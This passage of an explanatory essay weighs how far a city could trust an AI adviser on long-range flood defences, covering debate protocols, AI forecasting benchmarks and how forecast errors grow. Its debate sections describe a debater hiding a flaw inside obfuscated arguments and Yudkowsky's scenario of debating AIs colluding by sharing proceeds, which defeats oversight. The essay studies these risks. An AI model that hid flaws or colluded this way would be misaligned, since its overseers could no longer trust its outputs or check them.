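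This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*. It arose unplanned in earlier debate experiments, which Beth Barnes reported in 2020. In the flood case, a report could split its conclusion into thousands of claims about particular storms, hinges and pumps. The opponent might have good statistical reasons to think one of them is wrong and still lose every time it has to say which one.

### Prover and estimator

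Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the second debater's task. The first debater, called the *prover*, still breaks its answer into smaller claims. The second, the *estimator*, now only states how probable each claim is, instead of looking for the false one. The prover then chooses a claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. It defends that claim by breaking it down in turn, and a human judges the last claim. The prover's reward is proportional to the estimator's error, provided the prover got the direction right.

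Suppose the prover makes ten claims, and both sides know that exactly one is false but not which one. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and adds that they are not all true, so it can reject the conclusion without finding the false claim. The prover can object that a particular claim should get 100%, and will usually be right, but it gains only a tenth of a point. If it hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the error it can exploit shrinks to a hundredth.

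The main theorem has two parts. Against any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's expected reward low and doesn't need vastly more computation than the prover. An honest prover can win against any estimator, but only if it knows the answers to its own smaller claims and its argument is *stable*. An argument is stable if small doubts about the claims lead to only small doubts about the conclusion:

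$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho \times \varepsilon$$

Here *ε* is the largest chance that any one claim is wrong, and *ρ* measures how fragile the argument is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. The claim that most studies support the drug has a *ρ* of 4, so a 1% doubt about each study creates at most a 4% doubt about that claim. An argument with ten steps that must all be right has a *ρ* of 10.

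Fragile arguments are risky and also require more computation. The theorem guarantees an honest prover a reward of only 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels in the debate. With three levels, that is 1/256 for the argument about the drug and 1/10,000 for the ten-step chain. The estimator must be accurate to within a fraction of that reward, and the computation it needs rises with the square of the precision. Each extra claim per round also multiplies the computation by at least eight, so the prover can make only a few claims at a time.

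The protocol rejects a true answer if the only good argument for it is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose to err in this direction because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. That may suit a city that would rather reject a sound barrier than build a bad one. But flood defences often depend on long chains of parts that must all hold, so the protocol could reject a lot of sound barriers. Engineers would have to design for stability, for instance by adding a second line of gates so that no single failure lets the water in.

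The theorem also assumes that the human judges the final claim correctly. A person can do that for a wiring diagram, but the claim that councils in the 2070s will pay for maintenance may never break down into smaller claims that anybody can check today. A good estimator would give such claims moderate probabilities, and the council would learn that the prover hadn't established its conclusion.

An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three of the paper's authors found the error and fixed it in the July 2026 version. The experimental evidence is more limited. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see some positive signs in earlier experiments, in which debate led to more accurate judgements on standard sets of questions. Language models mostly played both the debaters and the judge. Because the questions have known answers,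 they are a fair test of whether debate helps a weak judge, but they don't show how debate would perform when a very capable debater deliberately hides a flaw.

### Outputs that people cannot check

Debate also works only if the two AIs actually compete. In MIRI's list *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that sufficiently intelligent systems could cooperate even if people set them against each other. An AI that designs dangerous machinery might offer a share of the proceeds to the AI that inspects the machinery. The prover-estimator rules make one debater's gain the other's loss, but only for rewards inside the debate.

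Yudkowsky also made a broader objection that applies to both proofs and debates. A plan affects people only through the real world, which they only partly understand. Someone in the thirteenth century could study an accurate drawing of an air conditioner and still not know why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physics that nobody knew then. He argued that if people could foresee all the effects of an AI's plans, the AI would be much weaker than people in the field those plans concern. He concluded that if an AI's output is powerful enough to stop others from building a dangerous AI, people could not check that output before using it.

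This is too strong as a general claim about capable AI. Nobody can efficiently find the factors of the large number in the debate example, but if an AI produces them, anyone can multiply them together to confirm they are right. A formal proof may take a brilliant mathematician years to find, but a short program can check it mechanically. In both cases people can be certain of a result they could never have found, even if the AI that produced it was trying to fool them.

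Checking is easy here because the AI can hand over the thing it claims to have found. The claim that a city won't flood is harder to check because it covers every storm for eighty years. A proof can sometimes cover all the cases at once. Ammann describes one tool for this, the Lyapunov function, which is a quantity that keeps falling as a system moves towards a stable state. If an AI finds such a function for a gate's controller, a checker can confirm that the gate settles in the closed position from any starting point in the model. Checking the function takes comparatively little work, even though finding it may be very hard.

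The proof still covers only what is in the model, and on that point Yudkowsky's objection holds. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a real example, in which attackers broke into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proofs about the software were sound, but they left out the physics that the attackers used, much like the case of the air conditioner.

How much this matters depends on what people want from the AI. Yudkowsky had in mind a single act that would prevent anyone else from building a dangerous AI, and he doubted that any safe, modest use of AI could do that. ARIA is betting on many smaller improvements, such as secure connections for power grids and water systems. These would help a city even if Yudkowsky is right that they won't stop a dangerous AI.

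### A theorem about trusted systems

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) proved in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and human-level all at once, as they define those terms. A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is *trusted* if some group of people assume it is accurate. It is *human-level* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

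The main example is a system that judges whether computer programs always finish running. The example uses a program *G* whose inputs are another program *P* and a record of the system's reasoning about *P*. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that *P* always finishes, *G* runs *P* on the same two inputs and then outputs something different from *P*'s output. Otherwise *G* stops immediately.

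If the system is accurate, *G* always finishes, because *G* runs only programs that the system has correctly approved. But the system can never approve *G*. If it did, someone could give *G* its own code and the record of that approval. *G* would then have to run itself and output something different from its own output, which is impossible. People who trust the system can therefore prove in a few lines that *G* always finishes, a verdict the system can never give. Retraining the system to handle *G* doesn't help, because the same construction yields a new program for the retrained system.

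These definitions are far stricter than calibration. Under them, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster is not accurate, because it is sometimes wrong, and a system that solved every problem except *G* would not be human-level. The city wants good probabilities about storms, not verdicts on programs that contain its own adviser, so the theorem doesn't rule out what it wants.

Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version for what they call calibration, though they use the word in an unusual sense. For every program, if the system has any chance of answering that the program will finish, that chance must be within 0.25 of the program's real chance of finishing. They show that any such system that itself always finishes running must answer "don't know" for some program that provably finishes at least 99% of the time. Ordinary calibration is an average over many forecasts, so a single program hardly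 affects it.

The theorem applies most directly to a guaranteed safe system's verifier, which is supposed never to approve a bad design. If people trust the verifier completely, they can prove some programs safe that it can't. This limit is acceptable for the city, because it has several thousand designs to choose from and needs only one good design that the verifier can approve.

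## How accurate AI forecasts are on questions that resolve soon

A city that cannot verify a plan itself can still check its adviser's *track record*, meaning how well the adviser scored on questions whose answers are now known. By late 2026, AI systems had a substantial record on questions that resolve within weeks or months, and the best systems forecast about as well as the best people. Researchers still dispute whether these systems have fully caught up and how much of their accuracy comes from copying other forecasters.

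The human standard in these comparisons is the *superforecaster*, a person with a record of being among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. In 2015 the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters forecasting 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as regular forecasters forecasting 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

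### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing test called ForecastBench. Entrants give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, and the institute scores them as the outcomes become known. The research organisation Epoch AI points out that no model can have learned the outcomes in training.

Each round has 500 questions. Half are *dataset questions*, which software generates from regularly updated records such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are *market questions*, which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, where many people bet on an event or state its probability. One market question was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Entrants can see the market's probability from ten days before their forecasts are due.

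It is hard to compare forecasters who answered different questions. The superforecasters took part only once, in July 2024, while today's AI systems answer questions about 2026. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, an analysis published under a pseudonym, explains how the institute adjusts for this on market questions. The institute takes an entrant's squared error on each question and subtracts the market's squared error on the same question. On the 57 market questions from their round that have resolved, the superforecasters averaged 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. The institute then adds the market's average error over all market questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026, and converts the total *B* into a Brier Index:

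$$\text{Brier Index} = 100 \times (1 - \sqrt{B})$$

Higher is better on this scale. A Brier score *B* of zero gives 100, and always answering 50%, which has a *B* of 0.25, gives 50. The superforecasters' *B* of 0.0596 gives 75.6.

The market's average error changes as new questions resolve, and every entrant's index changes with it, so only scores from the same date can be meaningfully compared. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed.

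### The claim of parity

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, which ranked highest among the AIs, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several language models. Another model then weighs the reasoning behind those forecasts and produces the final probability.

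If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems, the figure is about 15%. The human forecasts covered only 57 resolved market questions, so a real difference in accuracy could easily go undetected.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI had done before. The institute considers these questions the better test of judgement because they often concern one-off events. On dataset questions, it helps to look up figures and work out base rates, which language models do quickly. On a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters.

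Early rankings may not last. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* noted in April that four Google DeepMind models had overtaken the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March, but three had fallen back as more questions resolved.

The institute's main caveat is that the human forecasts on ForecastBench are old. Thirty-nine people submitted them in July 2024, and the institute's method of comparing them with new AI forecasts becomes less reliable as time passes. The uncertainty ranges also overlap so much that the institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, and until those results appear, the benchmark's human baseline remains the July 2024 forecasts.

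Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, argued in *Not So Fast* that those 39 people weren't working at their best. They mostly worked alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts as news comes in. The company cites a randomised trial in which teams consistently beat individuals.

The company has a commercial interest, but the objection is reasonable if the question is whether AI has matched the best human forecasters. The objection matters less to a city choosing an adviser. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the AI start-up FutureSearch can produce one in ten minutes for a few dollars. A city comparing several thousand designs could not commission a human team for each one.

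### Copying the market

Good Judgment also objects that an AI could score well by repeating the market's probability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 largely repeated the market probabilities it was shown. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them, and it submitted the exact market figure for 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus calculated that in August 2026, an entrant that submitted every market probability unchanged would have had an index of about 70.9 on market questions, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 did no better than this hypothetical entrant. The institute also runs some simple models that cannot search the news. These typically scored 51.5 without the market probability, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it, which is still lower than they would have scored by copying it exactly.

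A stricter test by Dominus compared 527 forecasters with the market probability on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the one entrants saw. It found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. With so many tests, a few forecasters will seem to beat the market by luck, and after correcting for this, none could be shown to beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Each would pass if tested alone, and Dominus argues that it is fair to read their results this way because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That argument is weaker for Cassi's system, because the institute chose it for its high score on many of the same questions.

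Some AI forecasters make money by betting against market prices. The Hindustan Times reports that a developer behind the start-up Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This is compatible with the ForecastBench results. The benchmark includes every question, but a trader chooses which prices to bet against, so a system that is worse than the market on average could still profit from the few prices it correctly identifies as wrong. The developer's return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, so it is weak evidence of what a typical system can do.

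An adviser that repeats a market's price adds little. Its ForecastBench score may overstate how well it will do when there is no market price to use, and no market offers a price for each of the city's designs.

### Head-to-head results at Metaculus

The forecasting website Metaculus compares people and AI systems on the same questions at about the same time. It combines the forecasts of ten professional forecasters with excellent records, and separately combines those of the ten best AI systems, or bots. It picks the bots using a different set of questions, so that luck in the selection doesn't inflate their score in the comparison. The professionals have three days for each question and can see one another's forecasts. The bots have an hour and a half and cannot see the professionals' answers.

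If the bots gave the actual outcome a probability of *p*_bots and the professionals gave it *p*_pros, the bots' score on that question is

$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{pros}}}\right)$$

Suppose the professionals give a storm gate an 80% chance of passing its test and the bots give it 70%. The bots score −13.4 if the gate passes and +40.5 if it fails. If 80% is the right probability, the bots lose an average of 2.6 points per question.

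| Season | Bot team's average score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Professional forecasters beat the bots in every season, but their lead has nearly disappeared. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, on average. By summer 2026, the difference was about 0.3%. When Good Judgment told the institute in July 2026 that the professionals had led by a large margin in every season, Metaculus had not yet published the spring or summer results. The spring results appeared that September in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), and the summer results on 1 December in *FutureEval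 Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

The summer result's reported p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of roughly six points in either direction, so the bots could really be several points ahead of or behind the professionals. Four individual professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

Bots have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to anyone. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reported that people took the top two places in the spring 2026 cup and a Preseen bot came third. Forecasters on Metaculus then gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer cup. A bot won it on 5 September, and other bots came second and fifth.

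Luck strongly affects these placings because a cup has only about fifty questions. Partway through the summer cup, only two of the ten highest-placed people from the spring were in the top ten again. The human entrants also may not be the world's best. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose writer works with Preseen, compares such contests to exhibition matches.

In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* concluded that AI systems now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions. The Metaculus results support the claim that AI equals the best people on questions of this kind, but they don't yet show that it beats them.

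### Leakage

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so developers often test a system on questions that have already resolved, which is called backtesting. They try to limit the system to information from before the event, and can score thousands of forecasts in a day. The danger is *leakage*, where information about the outcome reaches the system anyway.

Leakage can happen in two ways. The model's training data may include reports of the event, and telling the model to ignore the outcome does not remove that information. A search tool may also return a web page dated before the event but updated afterwards.

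When two forecasting scores are close, even a small leak of the answers can change which one is better. On ForecastBench questions that had already resolved, a system called AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.108, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters (lower is better). The system's developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results. If a system exactly as accurate as the superforecasters saw the answers to 3% of the questions and got those perfectly right, its score would fall from 0.111 to 0.108, which is the same gap. This doesn't prove that leakage caused AIA Forecaster's result, but a test on questions that have already resolved can't rule it out on its own.

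Backtests can also overstate a system's accuracy without any leakage. Developers can repeatedly rerun a system on the same past questions, changing its instructions each time. If they keep the best-scoring version, part of its score may come from fitting those particular questions. In 2024 a system called 539 slightly outscored the Metaculus crowd on 177 past questions, but another researcher who tested it on different questions did not reproduce the result.

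Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test as evidence against AI forecasting. The newspaper backtested an AI system on US interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards, with controls meant to keep later information from leaking in. The AI did about as well as the market, often by relying on market figures, while superforecasters did better. The test is small because the US central bank makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, and success at predicting them may not carry over to other subjects.

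### Calibration

The 2026 results from ForecastBench and Metaculus don't include separate calibration figures, so a system could match the superforecasters overall while stating probabilities that are consistently too high or too low. The most direct calibration figures are for older bots.

Metaculus analysed forecasts that bots made in the first half of 2025. It adjusted them using Platt scaling, which fits a curve to past results and uses it to move stated probabilities closer to the observed frequencies. On yes-or-no questions, this improved the bots' Brier scores by an average of 0.016, equivalent to the gain from correcting probabilities that were all about 13 percentage points off. The best systems of late 2026 are much stronger, so this figure may not describe them. However, Telling the Future found in August 2026 that AI forecasters were sometimes overconfident and sometimes misapplied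 the rules of probability.

Poor calibration is fairly easy to correct when a forecaster has answered many similar questions. If an adviser gives each of many gates a 95% chance of passing and only 85% pass, the city can read the adviser's "95%" as "85%". But the city can't learn such a correction for eighty-year forecasts, because it has no past ones to learn from.

Good calibration overall can also hide consistent errors on one subject. Astral Codex Ten reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, that year, and AI did solve one. A single miss at 5% is little cause for concern, but repeated misses in the same direction are more worrying. Several of those misses may, however, reflect one mistaken belief.

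### The questions behind the record

ForecastBench includes questions that resolve up to ten years ahead, but Good Judgment notes that most of those resolved so far had short horizons. Questions in the Metaculus Cup extend about four months ahead. For the flood defences, these results are directly relevant to forecasts of next month's closing test, less relevant to forecasts of costs over two years, and barely relevant to forecasts of protection over eighty years.

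Many of the questions are also easier than they sound. Dominus found that in half of ForecastBench's market questions, the market already put the probability within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. All ForecastBench questions have yes-or-no answers, although the institute planned to add questions about numerical ranges in autumn 2026. A council would often rather know the likely range of costs than the chance that they exceed one figure. Metaculus asks for such ranges, and in spring 2026 the bot team outscored the professionals on those questions, though the sample was small.

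The organisers also choose the questions, whereas a flood adviser has to think of them itself, including the ones about the farms next door. In Good Judgment's own trials, AI systems still struggled to write clear forecasting questions. They assumed that nonexistent data would be available and missed the political context that would make a question useful.

The forecasts also concern events that the forecaster doesn't influence, whereas the city's adviser helps decide what gets built, and its claims are conditional forecasts. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025. Experts the blog consulted a year later expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions. The institute is preparing a new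 test to measure the gap.

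## Whether short-range accuracy carries over to the distant future

The best AI systems now forecast events over the next few months about as well as the best people do. The city needs an eighty-year forecast, so this record helps only if accuracy on short-range questions carries over to long-range ones. Christiano calls this transfer. Mathematicians have worked out when accuracy carries over for an idealised forecaster who updates by Bayes' rule. There is less evidence about real forecasters, but there are a few studies of people and of AI systems.

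### Learning the whole future

Suppose two people start with different priors and then watch the same endless series of events. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that the two will almost certainly come to agree about the entire future, provided they agreed at the start about which events were possible. The theorem still applies if one of the two sets of probabilities is the true one, so a forecaster who never gives zero probability to something that could really happen will almost certainly come to assign nearly the true probabilities to everything still to come.

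To put this more exactly, let *F*ₙ(*A*) be the forecaster's probability for a future event *A* after *n* observations, and let *T*ₙ(*A*) be the true probability. The theorem guarantees that

$$\sup_{A}\,\lvert F_n(A) - T_n(A)\rvert \to 0$$

where *A* ranges over every future event, however distant. The largest error on any question shrinks to zero, so no distant question can lag behind forever. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, works through the proof.

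Miller and Sanchirico argued in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (1996) that the condition about possible events assumes much more than it seems to. Suppose one adviser is certain that each winter has a 50% chance of a major storm, and another is certain that the chance is 55%. Both think that any particular run of winters could happen. But the first is sure that half of all winters will be stormy in the long run, and the second is sure that 55% will be. Each rules out the long-run share that the other considers certain, so they never agree, no matter how many winters they watch.

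Miller and Sanchirico proved the theorem again using bets. Whenever the two advisers disagree about an event by more than some fixed amount, they can make a bet that both expect to win. If they keep disagreeing by that much forever, they can keep betting, and each is certain of coming out ahead on average. They therefore disagree about which long-run results are possible. Assuming that they agree about what is possible already rules out lasting disagreement, which is most of what the theorem was supposed to prove.

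One way to satisfy the condition is to give some prior weight, however small, to exactly the right description of the world, which economists call a "grain of truth". Bengio's broad prior might provide one. Miller and Sanchirico object that there are far more possible processes than any list of candidates can hold, so anyone who assumes that the right one is on the list must already know a lot. That assumption seems reasonable for tides, which follow laws that people can write down, but it is much harder to defend for the decisions of future councils.

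The theorem also puts no limit on how long agreement takes. QuantEcon simulated two forecasters watching biased coins, one who at first expected mostly tails and one who expected mostly heads. After 2,000 flips, their probabilities for the next flip differed by about a third of a percentage point, but their largest disagreement about any event in the whole future still averaged 30 percentage points across 80 coins.

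### Accuracy a fixed number of steps ahead

Kalai and Lehrer (1992), in *Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions*, studied a less demanding kind of learning called *weak merging*, in which the forecaster only has to become accurate about events settled within a fixed number of steps, such as the next ten or eighty. Noguchi (2015), in *Merging with a set of probability measures*, notes that this happens exactly when the forecasts for the next step become accurate.

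Weak merging is easier to achieve. If a forecaster spreads prior probability smoothly over every possible bias of a coin, its probabilities will eventually be accurate for the next flip, or the next eighty, but never for the whole infinite future, because it gives zero probability to the coin's exact bias. Noguchi points out that no single prior achieves weak merging for every possible process. A single prior can achieve it for every process in which the next step depends only on some fixed number of recent steps, and for many others.

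Weak merging covers the flood forecast in principle, because eighty years is a fixed horizon. But the forecaster might take a long time to become accurate at that range, and its short-range record can look good in the meantime.

Suppose a machine's true chance of failing at step *t* is 1/(*t* + 1), whatever happened before, and someone repairs it after each failure. A forecaster puts the chance at 1/(*t* + 1)². Both numbers shrink towards zero as *t* grows, so the forecaster's error about the next step does too. At step 100 the true chance is 0.99% and the forecast is 0.01%, a gap of less than one percentage point.

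At that moment someone asks for the probability that the machine will run without failing until step 1,000. The answer comes from multiplying the chances of surviving each step:

$$\text{True: } \prod_{t=100}^{999}\left(1-\frac{1}{t+1}\right) = \frac{100}{1000} = 10\%$$

$$\text{Forecast: } \prod_{t=100}^{999}\left(1-\frac{1}{(t+1)^2}\right) = \frac{100}{1000}\times\frac{1001}{101} \approx 99\%$$

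| Claim made at step 100 | True probability | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No failure at step 100 | 99.0% | 99.99% |
| No failure before step 110 | 90.9% | 99.9% |
| No failure before step 200 | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| No failure before step 1,000 | 10.0% | 99.1% |

The long forecast is wrong because it combines 900 small errors that all point the same way. Scoring the forecaster's next-step forecasts would barely reveal the problem. At step 100, the error in the next-step forecast adds about 0.0001 to the expected Brier score, while the error in the forecast about reaching step 1,000 adds about 0.79, some 8,000 times as much. The 900-step forecasts eventually become accurate, as weak merging requires, but they come within one percentage point of the truth only from about step 89,000 onwards.

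The stronger theorem does not apply here because its condition fails. The true chances of failure add up to infinity, so the machine is certain to keep having failures forever. But the chances the forecaster assigns add up to a finite number, so the forecaster is certain that the failures will eventually stop.

If the first failure ends the process for good, the condition holds again, because the forecaster gives some probability to every possible failure date. The guarantee is then true but useless, because the machine is certain to fail eventually, and after that the forecaster agrees with the truth because there is nothing left to predict. The same would apply to forecasts for a city that a flood could destroy.

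A defender of the adviser can fairly object that this forecaster is unusual in being certain of its formula and never learning from failures. If it had given the true formula a little prior weight, the evidence would soon have corrected it, since the true formula implies an average of 2.3 failures between steps 100 and 999 and the wrong one implies about 0.01. But the forecaster would be learning from failures that its client hoped to avoid.

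How well short-range accuracy carries over to the distant future depends on the kind of error. Suppose an AI adviser thinks the ground sinks 2 millimetres a year when it really sinks 5. Its forecast will be off by 3 millimetres next year and by 24 centimetres in eighty years, but a ground survey would catch the 3-centimetre gap after ten years. An error about a steady process grows in the record as well as in the forecast, while an error about the yearly risk of a rare disaster may not show up in the record until the disaster happens.

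### Uncertainty that nobody can remove

A forecaster who gave the machine a 10% chance of reaching step 1,000 would have been perfectly accurate and still couldn't have said whether it would fail. Better beliefs can correct an adviser that says 99%, but the outcome would remain uncertain at 10%. Some of the city's uncertainty is of this kind, which no amount of intelligence will remove.

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, argue that chaos puts a ceiling on prediction in many areas people care about. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. If the uncertainty doubles every *τ* days, a forecast that starts with an error of *e* stays within a tolerable error of *E* for

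$$\text{useful days} = \tau \log_2\left(\frac{E}{e}\right)$$

Suppose that errors in a forecast double every two days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely then extends the forecast by about twenty days, and another thousandfold improvement adds only twenty more. Extending it by eighty years would require measurements about 10⁴⁴⁰⁰ times more precise. Heninger and Johnson point out that quantum uncertainty rules out unlimited precision, and that in some systems it grows into visible differences surprisingly quickly.

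Weather is the standard example of a chaotic system. Beyond about ten days, detailed simulations of the atmosphere are less accurate than the historical averages for the same place and time of year. The averages remain useful because chaos often leaves the statistics of a system predictable. The city needs to know how often surges in the 2070s will be higher than the wall, not the date of every storm, and an adviser might estimate that frequency well.

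Heninger and Johnson add that even the statistics of a chaotic system can be unpredictable. Some chaotic systems can settle into any of several patterns of behaviour depending on how they start, and in others the pattern drifts. If the ocean off the city's coast could shift from one pattern of storms to another, the past frequency of surges might be a poor guide to the future. They also think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which would affect any forecast about future councils.

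Several readers replied that a good planner doesn't need to predict such things. One compared planning to pinball, where an expert keeps the ball in the parts of the table where they can control it. Another argued that an oracle with the right goals would propose plans that don't rely on predicting the unpredictable. For example, the operators of storm gates can close them when a two-day forecast shows a surge coming, so they don't need to know today what the weather will be in 2070.

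This is a good answer to the problem of predicting storms. It reduces what the adviser has to predict, but it also makes the plan depend on people being there to respond. One reader pointed out that tiny nudges can steer a chaotic system if the controller knows its state well enough. Another answered that the control has to be continuous, because the system will drift off course once the controller loses contact with it. The gates similarly protect the city only while someone maintains them, watches the forecasts and closes them in time. The adviser no longer has to forecast the weather in 2070, but still has to predict whether the council will be doing this work then.

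A planner also has to know what it can't predict. For example, the forecaster who gave the machine a 99% chance of reaching step 1,000 would have seen no reason to buy a spare.

### Long-range forecasts by people

People have made long-range forecasts for centuries, but it is hard to learn much from them. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that most arguments rest on anecdotes, with optimists listing old forecasts that now look prescient and pessimists listing failures. The ideal test would collect many forecasts made with different methods and wait at least ten years for the outcomes.

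The psychologist Philip Tetlock started such a test in the 1980s. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, analysed judgements that people made in 1988 and 1997 about the risk of certain events within 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose things that seldom change, such as national borders and which countries have nuclear weapons, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Because such changes are rare, anyone who always predicts "no change" will usually be right, so it is more informative to compare different groups of forecasters.

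Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but had no advantage on changes to borders. On topics where expertise gave no edge in the shorter forecasts, accuracy also fell faster as the horizon lengthened. This is some of the most direct evidence that short-range skill carries over. It suggests the city should check its adviser's record subject by subject. If the adviser beats a simple base rate on next year's subsidence but not on next year's council budget, the council should expect the adviser's budget forecasts to become useless at a shorter horizon than its subsidence forecasts. However, the study covers only a few topics in world politics, and its longest horizon is less than a third of the city's.

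The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covered much longer horizons. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people, including superforecasters and specialists in the relevant fields, forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some questions would resolve within a few years, and 38 of them had by mid-2025. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on these 38, and that both did much better than educated members of the public.

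*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups disagreed about the long run, with the specialists more pessimistic, especially about AI. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. The merging theorems suggest one reason, which is that forecasters with different priors come to agree by watching events, and very few events in those four months bore on the long-run dangers of AI.

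The groups scored about the same on the 38 questions, so near-term accuracy couldn't settle which group to believe about long-term risk. The city has the same problem choosing between the two ice-sheet models, which fit the existing measurements equally well.

Both groups in the tournament also underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July of that year. Top forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress since then, which suggests a mistaken belief about its pace.

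A mistake about the pace of change causes larger errors the further ahead one forecasts. Suppose something doubles every year and a forecaster thinks it doubles every two years. The forecast will be 29% too low after one year and 97% too low after ten. The forecaster can correct the mistake after seeing a few years of data, but that is too late for a council that has already poured the concrete. There is also no simple rule for adjusting such forecasts in advance. The same two groups *overestimated* improvements in climate technology, so a council that assumed they were always too cautious about technology would have made its climate forecasts worse.

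### How errors grow in AI world models

Researchers can test long-range predictions much faster in AI systems by using small simulated worlds, where a long future takes only seconds. In *SmallWorlds*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of world model on tasks that included simple physics, such as objects rolling, spinning and colliding. Each model saw ten steps of a scene, then predicted the next ninety without seeing what actually happened.

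One model, MoSim, had low errors over short stretches, but its errors grew exponentially as it predicted further ahead. Li and colleagues suggest this is partly because it predicts each state only from the one before, so it has little opportunity to correct its errors. The errors of the other three models changed less. Those models may gradually have lost the details and relied on general patterns in how such objects move.

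Although MoSim's error grew exponentially, it started so small that, on one task with a rotating object, its average over ninety steps was still more than 9,000 times smaller than the next best model's. In another task, the models' errors fell as the horizon grew, since a spinning object eventually comes to rest and is then easy to predict. Distance in time is a poor measure of difficulty on its own, because difficulty depends on whether the system amplifies or dampens small differences.

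Models that generate video of imagined futures also get worse over long simulations. In the PAN Team's *World Reasoning Arena* (2026), errors built up in every model tested. But the benchmark mainly measures whether a long video stays smooth and consistent, so it is weaker evidence about whether the predicted events would happen.

Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, compared three versions of a world model that predicts how a dot moves around two rooms joined by a door. A planner used each version to steer the dot towards a goal. Each goal was a place the dot had reached later in a recorded run, 25 frames later for near goals and 100 frames later for far goals. The one-step error in the table is relative to the error from predicting that nothing moves, which would score 1.

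| World model | One-step error | Near goals reached | Far goals reached | Average final distance from far goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's early version | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 40.5 |
| Original developers' version | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 122.5 |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 116.6 |
| None (random actions) | none | 18% | 0% | 111.1 |

Better one-step prediction led to better plans for near goals, but for far goals the least accurate model produced by far the best plans. With the two more accurate models, the dot reached more goals than it did with random actions but finished farther from its goal on average. Giving the planner three times as many steps raised the least accurate model's success rate to 80%, but the other two reached only 14% and 26%, and most of their failures were from overshooting. Singh suggests that an accurate model may make the planner more confident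 and lead it to choose extreme actions, but did not test this.

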